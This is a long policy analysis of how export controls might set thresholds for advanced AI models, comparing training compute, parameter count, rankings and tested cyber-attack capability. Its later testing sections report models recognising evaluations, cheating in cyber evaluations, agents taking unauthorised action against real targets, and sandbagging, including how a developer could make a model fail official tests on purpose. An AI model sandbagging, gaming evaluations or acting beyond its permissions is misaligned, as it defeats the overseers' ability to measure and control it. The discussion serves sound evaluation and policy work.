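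The top-ten test is the most troublesome. The draft names no organisation to do the ranking, and those that rank models often disagree because they use different tasks and scoring methods. A model also needs to do well on only one of several criteria, which include overall performance, specialised abilities, safety performance, training efficiency and the number of requests users send it worldwide. A model could therefore need a licence because it was unusually safe, or because it was popular, even if it was cheap and mediocre.

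A ranking has a further drawback for exporters, because a model's position can change with what other companies do, even when the model is exactly as dangerous as before. A developer might sign a contract to deliver weights while its model ranked eleventh, then find a week later that it ranked tenth because a rival had withdrawn a product. More often, new models would push older ones down the list.

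The test makes more sense if its purpose is to protect China's commercial lead. ChinaTalk sorts the draft's controls into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security, and puts the thresholds for large models in the first group. Ranking among the world's best is roughly the right measure for a ministry that wants to keep its best technology at home. Other entries in the draft deal with misuse more directly. They would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

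Its entries on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, come closest to a capability threshold. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, their criteria include how deeply an agent can carry out a task, its accuracy and success rate, and its ability to operate computer systems. Testers can measure these, but the results would reflect an agent's usefulness more than its danger, since an agent that books travel reliably would also score well.

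The commerce ministry said that it had drawn on international practice and that most entries had specific technical indicators, to give companies a clear boundary, in published answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The compute and size thresholds do give a clear boundary, but the ranking does not. Comments closed on 15 November, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国技术出口禁限目录将增列部分AI、生物医药、光伏技术*, and no final text appears to have followed by early December. The interim registration requirement has not stopped exports. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from an account run by China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week of the announcement and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

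### Two models and the compute estimate

Compute and size can give opposite answers about the same model. The reason lies in the formula from the American technical note, which engineers usually write for language models as

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where C is training compute. In a dense model every parameter is active for every token. A sparse model, often called a mixture of experts, divides much of its network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token, so its active parameters are a small fraction of the total.

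Suppose a sparse model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active, and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is about a seventh of the 10^26 compute threshold, so the model exceeds only the size threshold. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and exceeds only the compute threshold. The dense model has a sixth as many parameters but takes about eight times as much compute to train. Neither parameter count nor training compute shows which model is better at breaking into a network.

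The rule has to specify active parameters. If an exporter put the sparse model's total parameters into the formula, the result would be 5.8 × 10^26, forty times too high. The American note avoided this error by using the number of operations actually performed, but its worked example was a single dense layer, in which total and active parameters are the same.

A small change in training can decide whether a model near the compute threshold needs a licence. The dense model reaches 10^26 operations after about 42 trillion tokens. If the developer stopped at 41 trillion, the model would have had 82% of its planned training and would probably be only slightly weaker, but it would need no licence. A checkpoint saved at that point would not need one either. The size test, by contrast, would cover even a useless early checkpoint of the sparse model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters from the first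 day of training, when they are still random.

### The four measures compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that the developer cooperates.

| Measure | Closeness to the danger | Ease of checking | Known before training ends | Resistance to evasion | Acceptability to other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose | Good | Yes | Moderate | Fairly good, though 10^26 spares Chinese models |
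| Model size | Very loose | Very good | Yes | Poor | Uncertain |
| Ranking | Loose | Poor unless members agree on one ranking | No | Poor | Poor |
| Tested capability | Close, if the tests are good | Difficult | Only in part | Depends on the testers | Good in principle, if members trust the testers |

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June shows that training compute is only loosely related to danger. In Anthropic's comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable's exploit demonstration. No Chinese model is thought to have used 10^26 operations in training, so a threshold at that level would not have covered a model capable of this task. However, this was a single and apparently rather easy task, and larger training runs may well still matter for harder attacks.

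Training compute also misses some improvements in capability. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and a finished model often does better when it can work for longer on each problem, which doesn't increase its training compute. Specialised models can fall below a compute threshold too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, when explaining why it wanted controls, gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. Such models generally take far less compute to train than a leading language model, so entry 4E091 would probably not have covered the bureau's own example.

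Compute is much easier to check, because an auditor can estimate it in two independent ways. The first is to apply the formula above to the developer's records of parameters and tokens. The second is to work from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. If a company claimed to have used a tenth as much compute but its data centre ran that many chips for three months, the auditor would have reason to doubt the claim. Outsiders without access to the company's records have to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's, which may be good enough for describing an industry but are a weak basis for prosecuting an exporter.

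Counting parameters is even easier, since anyone who has the weights can do it in minutes. But the leading American companies do not publish the size of their closed models, so a foreign government would have to trust the American authorities' figures.

Size is the easiest measure to evade, because developers choose how many parameters a model has. The developer of the sparse model could cut it from 2.4 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion, keep 60 billion active, and leave its compute unchanged, and neither of the two numerical tests would apply. It could also supply two models of 1.5 trillion parameters each, with a small program that sends each request to one of them. Evading a compute threshold is usually harder, because the developer has to give up some training or find another source for what the model would have learned. A company could avoid a ranking by keeping its model out of public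 evaluations. This is a serious gap, because a private sale of unreleased weights is among the transfers a government would most want to know about.

Developers can run capability tests on checkpoints during training, but an early result may be a poor predictor of the finished model's capabilities. Only compute and size let a company plan ahead with confidence.

Other governments would probably accept a compute threshold more readily than the alternatives. The United States and China both arrived at 10^26 operations, and the same number appears in SB 53, California's law on the safety of frontier models. But if it were the only test in an international arrangement, it would at present restrict any American model above it and no Chinese models, and American negotiators would be unlikely to agree to that. A size threshold of 2 trillion parameters would cover four Chinese models and an unknown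 number of American ones. A ranking would put the burden on whoever is ahead, so the states with the most to contribute would have the most reason to stay out.

Tested capability is fairer in principle because models that can do the same harm get the same treatment, however their developers built them. But each government would want to know who ran the tests, and some would be reluctant to show others what their own models can do.

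### Compute as a filter, capability as the decision

Drafters can combine measures, using compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which models need a licence. Expert opinion, as far as anyone has measured it, leans towards this approach.

The best evidence comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's own network, and 166 took part. The participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average rating of 1.56. They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable (1.46). Compute thresholds do well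 on verifiability but rather badly on being future-proof.

Survey participants disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute (standard deviation 0.97). They tended to reject a single compute threshold (−0.53), and they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

Using compute to pick out systems for closer examination was more popular, but mostly outside industry. Participants from academia, government and civil society rated the idea 0.79 on average, while those from the private sector rated it −0.17. Only about a fifth of the participants who stated their sector worked in the private sector, so the −0.17 average comes from a small group. Companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, which may explain part of the gap.

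Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. Twenty-six argued that compute thresholds should be combined with other kinds of threshold, 3 thought compute was enough by itself, and 4 strongly opposed using it. The most common argument for compute, made by 19 participants, was that regulators can apply it before anyone has built or released a system. The most common objection, made by 25, was that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 warned that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

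These results are a better guide to regulation in general than to export controls, which the published findings do not address. About 61% of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the survey provides little evidence of what the Chinese or Indian government would accept. It is also more than two years old.

The argument for a filter still holds without the survey. Under entry 4E091, a model above the compute line needed a licence, which would probably be refused for buyers from most countries. If the line were too low, harmless models would lose their export markets. With a filter, the same mistake would only require the developer to do a round of testing. Drafters can therefore set the line well below the level at which they expect danger, and so miss fewer dangerous models.

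The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a somewhat similar approach, although it regulates models on the European market rather than exports. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Both invented models would exceed the European threshold, as would the largest Chinese models. A filter set at California's threshold of 10^26 would miss the sparse model.

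A second trigger based on size would add little work and would catch a few more models. If the sparse model had trained on 25 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, its compute would be 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, but its 2.4 trillion parameters would still trigger testing. Small specialised models would fall below both thresholds. To cover them, the arrangement would need something like the Commission's power of designation, so that a member with evidence of a dangerous ability could request a test regardless of the model's size.

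The main drawback of a low cutoff is the amount of testing it requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed in 2025 that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models by several multiples each year, so the number of models above any fixed cutoff grows quickly. The tests are also less reliable than the cutoff that triggers them. Survey participants tended to agree that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set, with an average score of 1.46 outside the private sector and 0.67 in industry.

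The arrangement would also need a rule for untested models above the compute threshold. If they could be exported freely, a government with too few testers could control nothing. If they needed a licence indefinitely, compute alone would determine which models were controlled until they were tested, and a slow government could block a company's exports by never finishing the tests. A licence requirement that lapsed after perhaps 90 days, unless the tests found a dangerous capability, would avoid both problems, provided the deadline didn't apply to developers that delayed the testing.

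## Setting a threshold by testing what a model can do

If a developer wants to export a model that is above the compute filter, an official has to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need a licence. A first draft of the control list entry might cover "AI models with significant offensive cyber capability". Two officials could disagree about whether the same model's capability is "significant", so the exporter couldn't predict the decision. To make the entry usable, its drafters need to specify which harm and attacker it concerns, which tasks to test, how much effort testers must make, what score triggers the licence requirement, the margin for error, and who does the testing.

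### The harm and the attacker

The entry could target criminals who break into company networks to steal or lock data. Skilled gangs already do this without AI. A model adds to the danger if it lets unskilled people do the same, or if it carries out attacks on its own, so that one gang can attack hundreds of companies at once.

To find out how much a model helps unskilled people, researchers can run an uplift trial. They give two groups of volunteers the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the success rates. Testing what a model can do alone needs no volunteers and is much easier to repeat. The draft entry will therefore cover models that can break into a company network without human help, at a cost a small gang could afford. It will not cover models that are mediocre at attacking networks alone but excellent at helping people do it.

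AI companies wrote capability thresholds before governments did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' published safety policies and lists nine that set such thresholds. Most of these thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. A company uses them to decide when to strengthen its own precautions, so it can choose wording that relies on its own judgement. Microsoft's policy refers to "meaningful uplift" and "significant capability uplift". In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the one METR compared, the test is whether a model gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds to expected harm "at severe scale".

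A licensing officer would first have to ask what baseline the uplift is measured against, because a model could give large uplift over the tools of 2021 but almost none over a chatbot that anyone can use today. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its threshold on helping novices with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons.

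An exact threshold for cyberattacks might be that programmers with no security training are at least twice as likely to break into a test network within five days with the model as with a search engine and freely downloadable models. An officer could check test results against this threshold, though people could dispute every number in it.

Anthropic's policy is partly this precise. It defines a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a doubling of the rate, but the company still has to judge whether automated research plausibly caused much of it. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None is for cyberattacks, although METR had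 listed cyber operations among the risks covered by an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the company's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this threshold.

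"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for a company's own precautions but would make a poor legal test. Failed attempts never fully prove that a model lacks an ability, and two companies with the same results could reach opposite conclusions. The definition may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains it.

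### Tasks that stand for the harm

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed results on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Many of its tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that came before Mythos 5, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

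These challenges test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

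AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, comes closer to answering that. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no deliberately planted way in. The model is given a goal and a connection to the network but no login details, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

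The test was still easier than a real attack. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

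The draft entry will use hardened networks rather than weak ones. Weakly defended companies are probably the most likely victims, but a threshold based on weak networks would cover many models, including some that anyone can download. Zero Energy also separates current models clearly, and the dividing line matches OpenAI's ratings, which are "High" for GPT-5.6 Sol and possibly "Critical" for Astra.

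One range is too few for a legal test, since a model might succeed through a trick that happens to work on that network. Experts need a long time to build each range, so most of the test will have to consist of shorter tasks. The draft entry will use 400 shorter tasks that would each take a professional one to eight hours. Members would have to write many of these themselves, because in May 2026 AISI's set of short cyber tasks contained only six that take eight hours or more.

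Drafters should check a task's difficulty by running models on it, because designers' difficulty labels can be misleading. The security company Irregular sorts its tests on real software and hardware into difficulty levels. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of "Easy" challenges, 15% of "Medium" ones and 17% of "Hard" ones. The top label, "Elite", was a better guide to difficulty, since neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenge at that level.

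### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends heavily on how much work the testers let it do, which they usually limit by capping the tokens it may read and write on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with a cap of 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million.

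A higher token cap alone could therefore take a model over the threshold. In AISI's set of short cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. If the same were true of the draft entry's 400 tasks, a model that scored 45% under a lower cap could score 53% under a generous one. METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure has to account for spending when extra spending raises the score a lot. Cyberattacks clearly call for the second kind of measure, since a model can test an exploit and try again if it fails.

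Government testers use different token caps. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per task on its main cyber test. AISI allows up to 100 million on its ranges. The two institutes count tokens differently and set different tasks, but the gap is too large for members to apply one cut-off to both sets of results.

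The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.78

so a score of 40% becomes 78%. But if the model always solves the same 40% of tasks and always fails the rest, extra attempts change nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between. Allowing several attempts is fair because criminals can retry as well, though a real company might notice the first failure.

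Better agent software also raises scores. This software lets a model run commands, keep notes and recover from mistakes as it attacks a network. AISI uses simple agent software to measure time horizons so that it can compare models over the years, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. An export control should not copy that choice, since a buyer will use the best tools available. Under the draft entry, testers will use a standard agent program or the developer's own, whichever gives the higher score. The entry will allow three attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

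Testing at this level is affordable for a company that can train such a model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, three attempts at all 400 tasks would cost about $200,000, and most of the tasks would be shorter.

### Whether safeguards should count

Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. AISI disabled them for Zero Energy. This is plainly right for a transfer of weights, because the recipient can train the model to stop refusing. But a remote user gets the model with its safeguards on, so a test without them overstates what that user can do.

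Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a test without safeguards would give them much the same score. A test with safeguards would separate them, but a model's legal status could then change suddenly whenever somebody found a jailbreak, which would make it very hard for exporters to plan.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first rates what a model can do, then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that the company rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" and still released it to a small group of vetted customers. An arrangement could likewise use capability to determine whether a model is on the list, and safeguards to set the terms of the licence. Remote access with well-tested safeguards might qualify for a general licence covering most customers, while each transfer of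 weights would need its own licence. Developers with good safeguards may resent having their product on the list, but the easier licence would give them a reason to keep improving those safeguards.

Filtering is harder to classify. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model never learns it, and its low score is accurate. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo it. Testers should therefore do some further training themselves before they test weights for export. Filtering will probably help less against cyberattacks, since much of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

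### The cut-off and its margin of error

Drafters should tie the cut-off to the harm rather than choosing a round number. They could run a dozen existing models on both the 400 tasks and several hardened ranges, then find the task score above which models usually break into the ranges. That score, say 50%, would be the cut-off.

Any test uses only a sample of the tasks it might have used, so the score is an estimate. For a score p on n independent tasks, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

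1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 50% on 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, so 400 tasks would reduce it to 4.9 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,400.

The number of tasks in a test affects which models need a licence. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, a model with a true rate of 55% should need one, but it would score below the threshold about 13% of the time on a test of 100 tasks. With 400 tasks, this falls to about 2%.

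The formula assumes that success on one task is independent of success on another, which is often false. All 41 tasks in ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, concern flaws in the same component of the Chrome browser. A model with detailed knowledge of that component will do well across the test, so the uncertainty about its general hacking ability is greater than the formula gives.

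Results from ranges are much less precise, because testers seldom run more than a dozen attempts. The table gives some of AISI's results, including one from a joint assessment with CAISI. It also gives the 95% interval that each count implies for the model's true success rate on that range.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
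| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial systems, which the earlier version had failed to do. This is better evidence that the model had improved.

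Larger tests show clearer differences. On CAISI's main cyber test, which has 285 challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%. DeepSeek's score is less certain because CAISI estimated it from only part of the test, but the gap to GPT-5.5 is far too wide to be due to chance. Across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the leading American ones.

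The draft entry needs a safety margin because a missed model could do lasting harm, while listing a harmless model would mean some paperwork and perhaps a lost sale for its developer. The simplest rule is to require a licence if the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. On a 400-task test, a model would then need a licence if it completed at least 181 tasks, or about 45%. A model with a true success rate of 50% would fall below that score only about 3% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 42% would need a licence about one time in ten. With only 100 tasks, the score that triggers a licence would fall to 41%, so developers would have a reason to cooperate with a longer test.

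This margin covers only sampling error. It does not allow for better agent software released after the test, and nobody has published figures showing how large that allowance should be. Members could lower the threshold by another five or ten points, but that would restrict more harmless models. Requiring a retest after important changes would probably be better.

### Who tests, and when

The developer knows its model best and can test it first. But a developer that wants to avoid a licence also wants a low score, whereas the usual worry about AI tests is that companies exaggerate. Members should therefore have a government institute repeat at least part of the test, with enough access to change the agent software and train the model further.

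Limited access to a model can restrict what an institute learns about it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It finished The Last Ones once, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A week was enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models, but a borderline model would have needed much more testing.

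Under the draft entry, the test should take place after training and before the first transfer of weights. The result should stand until the developer trains the model further. Mythos Preview illustrates the need for this condition, since a later version had stronger results under the same name.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to reveal nothing about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of its research. This is not evidence that the agent would then deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

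AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes an unintended shortcut will usually score too high, which could put a harmless model on the list. Testers therefore need to read the records of the runs as well as count the successes. They also need secure facilities. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Few governments could run such tests safely now.

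Sandbagging is the more serious problem for export controls, because the developer would benefit from it. A developer could train its model to fail whenever a task looked like an official test. Testers can make this harder by disguising tasks as ordinary work, and can look for it by checking whether a little extra training produces a suspiciously large improvement.

With these choices made, the entry might read:

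> This entry covers AI models, and their weights, that can take control of hardened computer networks without human help. A model meets this description if the upper end of the 95% interval for its score on the members' current test reaches 50%. The test has at least 400 tasks. Testers disable the model's safeguards, run it with the most effective agent software available to them, and give it no login details. They allow three attempts per task, of up to 100 million tokens each. A result is valid until the developer trains the model further.

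This wording is much longer than "significant offensive cyber capability" but about as long as many existing entries. An exporter can read it and estimate the result before applying.

### The American order of June 2026 and its secret threshold

The United States has a capability threshold for cyberattacks, but exporters cannot read it. President Trump signed the order that led to it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The order instructs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

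Under the order, developers can voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The order does not deal with exports, and it states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

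Officials had 60 days, until 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. Later that month the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. By early December the government did not appear to have publicly named any model as covered.

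A good reason to keep the tasks secret is that public tasks could end up in training data, and models would then score well because they had seen the answers. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, put it eight months behind. DeepSeek may have reported only the tests that suited it, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had trained on public tests. But V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private programming test (44% against 78%) than on a public one (74% against 81%).

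Under export controls, a company that knew the test tasks could also train its model to fail them. An intelligence agency can test models on targets it could never publish. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that a US official told reporters Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

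The threshold should still be public. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out that the government has for decades published the limits in its export controls, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review its model. She also asks for a fixed review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop it.

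The case for publishing the threshold is even stronger for an international arrangement. A member cannot write a number it has never seen into its own law, and it would have good reason to suspect that the NSA had set a secret number to suit American companies. Members could publish the rule, the scoring method and perhaps 40 sample tasks, and keep the real test secret.

Members would still have to trust one another with the real tasks. Five institutes could each write 80 of the 400 tasks and keep them secret. If one institute leaked its tasks to a national developer, a model with a true success rate of 55% could fail all 80 on purpose, solve 176 of the other 320 and finish at 44%, just under the threshold. But the other members would notice that it had scored zero on one institute's tasks and about 55% on everyone else's. The arrangement would also need a rule on when members accept one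 another's results.

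## How long a threshold restricts anything: open models, copying and rival suppliers

A licence requirement can stop a buyer only while the buyer has no other supplier. Officials use the term "foreign availability" for a comparable item that somebody outside the controls will supply. For machine tools, availability depends partly on quantity, since a foreign factory that makes ten a year cannot supply every customer the regime refuses. Open-weight models have no such limit, because any number of people can copy the same file. Once a developer anywhere publishes weights that pass the capability threshold, refusing a licence for an equally capable closed model costs the exporter a sale with almost no benefit to security.

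A closed model from a non-member weakens the control less than an open model does. Its developer can sell remote access to buyers whom members refuse, but it keeps the weights, so it can later close those accounts, and other governments can press it to do so.

Some customers will move away from closed models before export controls cut them off. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their security company, Hacktron, tests open models partly because a closed model might become subject to export controls. They ran each of eight models in the company's own bug-finding system on a small web application whose maintainers had already fixed 15 flaws. The open models did slightly worse than the best closed ones.

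### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown daily since then because nobody has released a better open model. For other well-known open models, the lag at release ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo).

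The gap is wider for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined measure of what models can do. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is slightly longer, but the two organisations use different tests, so the difference is not evidence that the gap has started to widen again.

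Most of these figures could understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The difference may be because open developers are tuning their models to the public tests. Raschka points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. An export control covers weights from the day they exist, so the lag should be measured from that day, which comes before the product launch.

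A person who downloads a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. These hardware needs will delay amateurs more than criminals with money, who can rent the chips. Even amateurs do not wait very long, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

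### A worked lifetime

Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its general index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose that members set a threshold equivalent to 7 points above the best open model, and that open models improve at the same rate. The number of months until an open model reaches the threshold is

12 × 7 / 14 = 6

The Wassenaar Arrangement amends its lists only once a year, and its latest changes took almost another year to come into force in the EU. If a threshold agreed in December 2026 followed the same timetable, an open model would pass it in June 2027, about five months before European exporters had to apply for their first licence.

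The rate of progress is the least certain assumption. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January the best open models had been four months, or 8 points, behind on average. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models gained that much in four months, they were improving at 24 points a year. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, which implies 28 points a year. Neither study was designed to measure the rate, and one or two big releases can distort estimates over such short periods, but both suggest that six months is optimistic.

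The table gives the time until an open model reaches the threshold, for different margins and rates.

| Threshold's margin above the best open model | At 7 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 7 months | 3.5 months | 2 months |
| 7 points | 12 months | 6 months | 3.5 months |
| 14 points | 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |

With a larger margin, open models take longer to reach the threshold, but the control also takes longer to begin restricting anything. If the best closed model is 8 points ahead of the best open one, a threshold 14 points above the open model is 6 points above any closed model. If both improve by 14 points a year, closed models would reach the threshold in about five months and open models in twelve, so the control would restrict something for only about seven months. A threshold 8 points above the best open model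 would also give about seven months, starting immediately. Wherever members set the threshold, they cannot restrict a given level of capability for longer than open developers take to catch up with closed ones.

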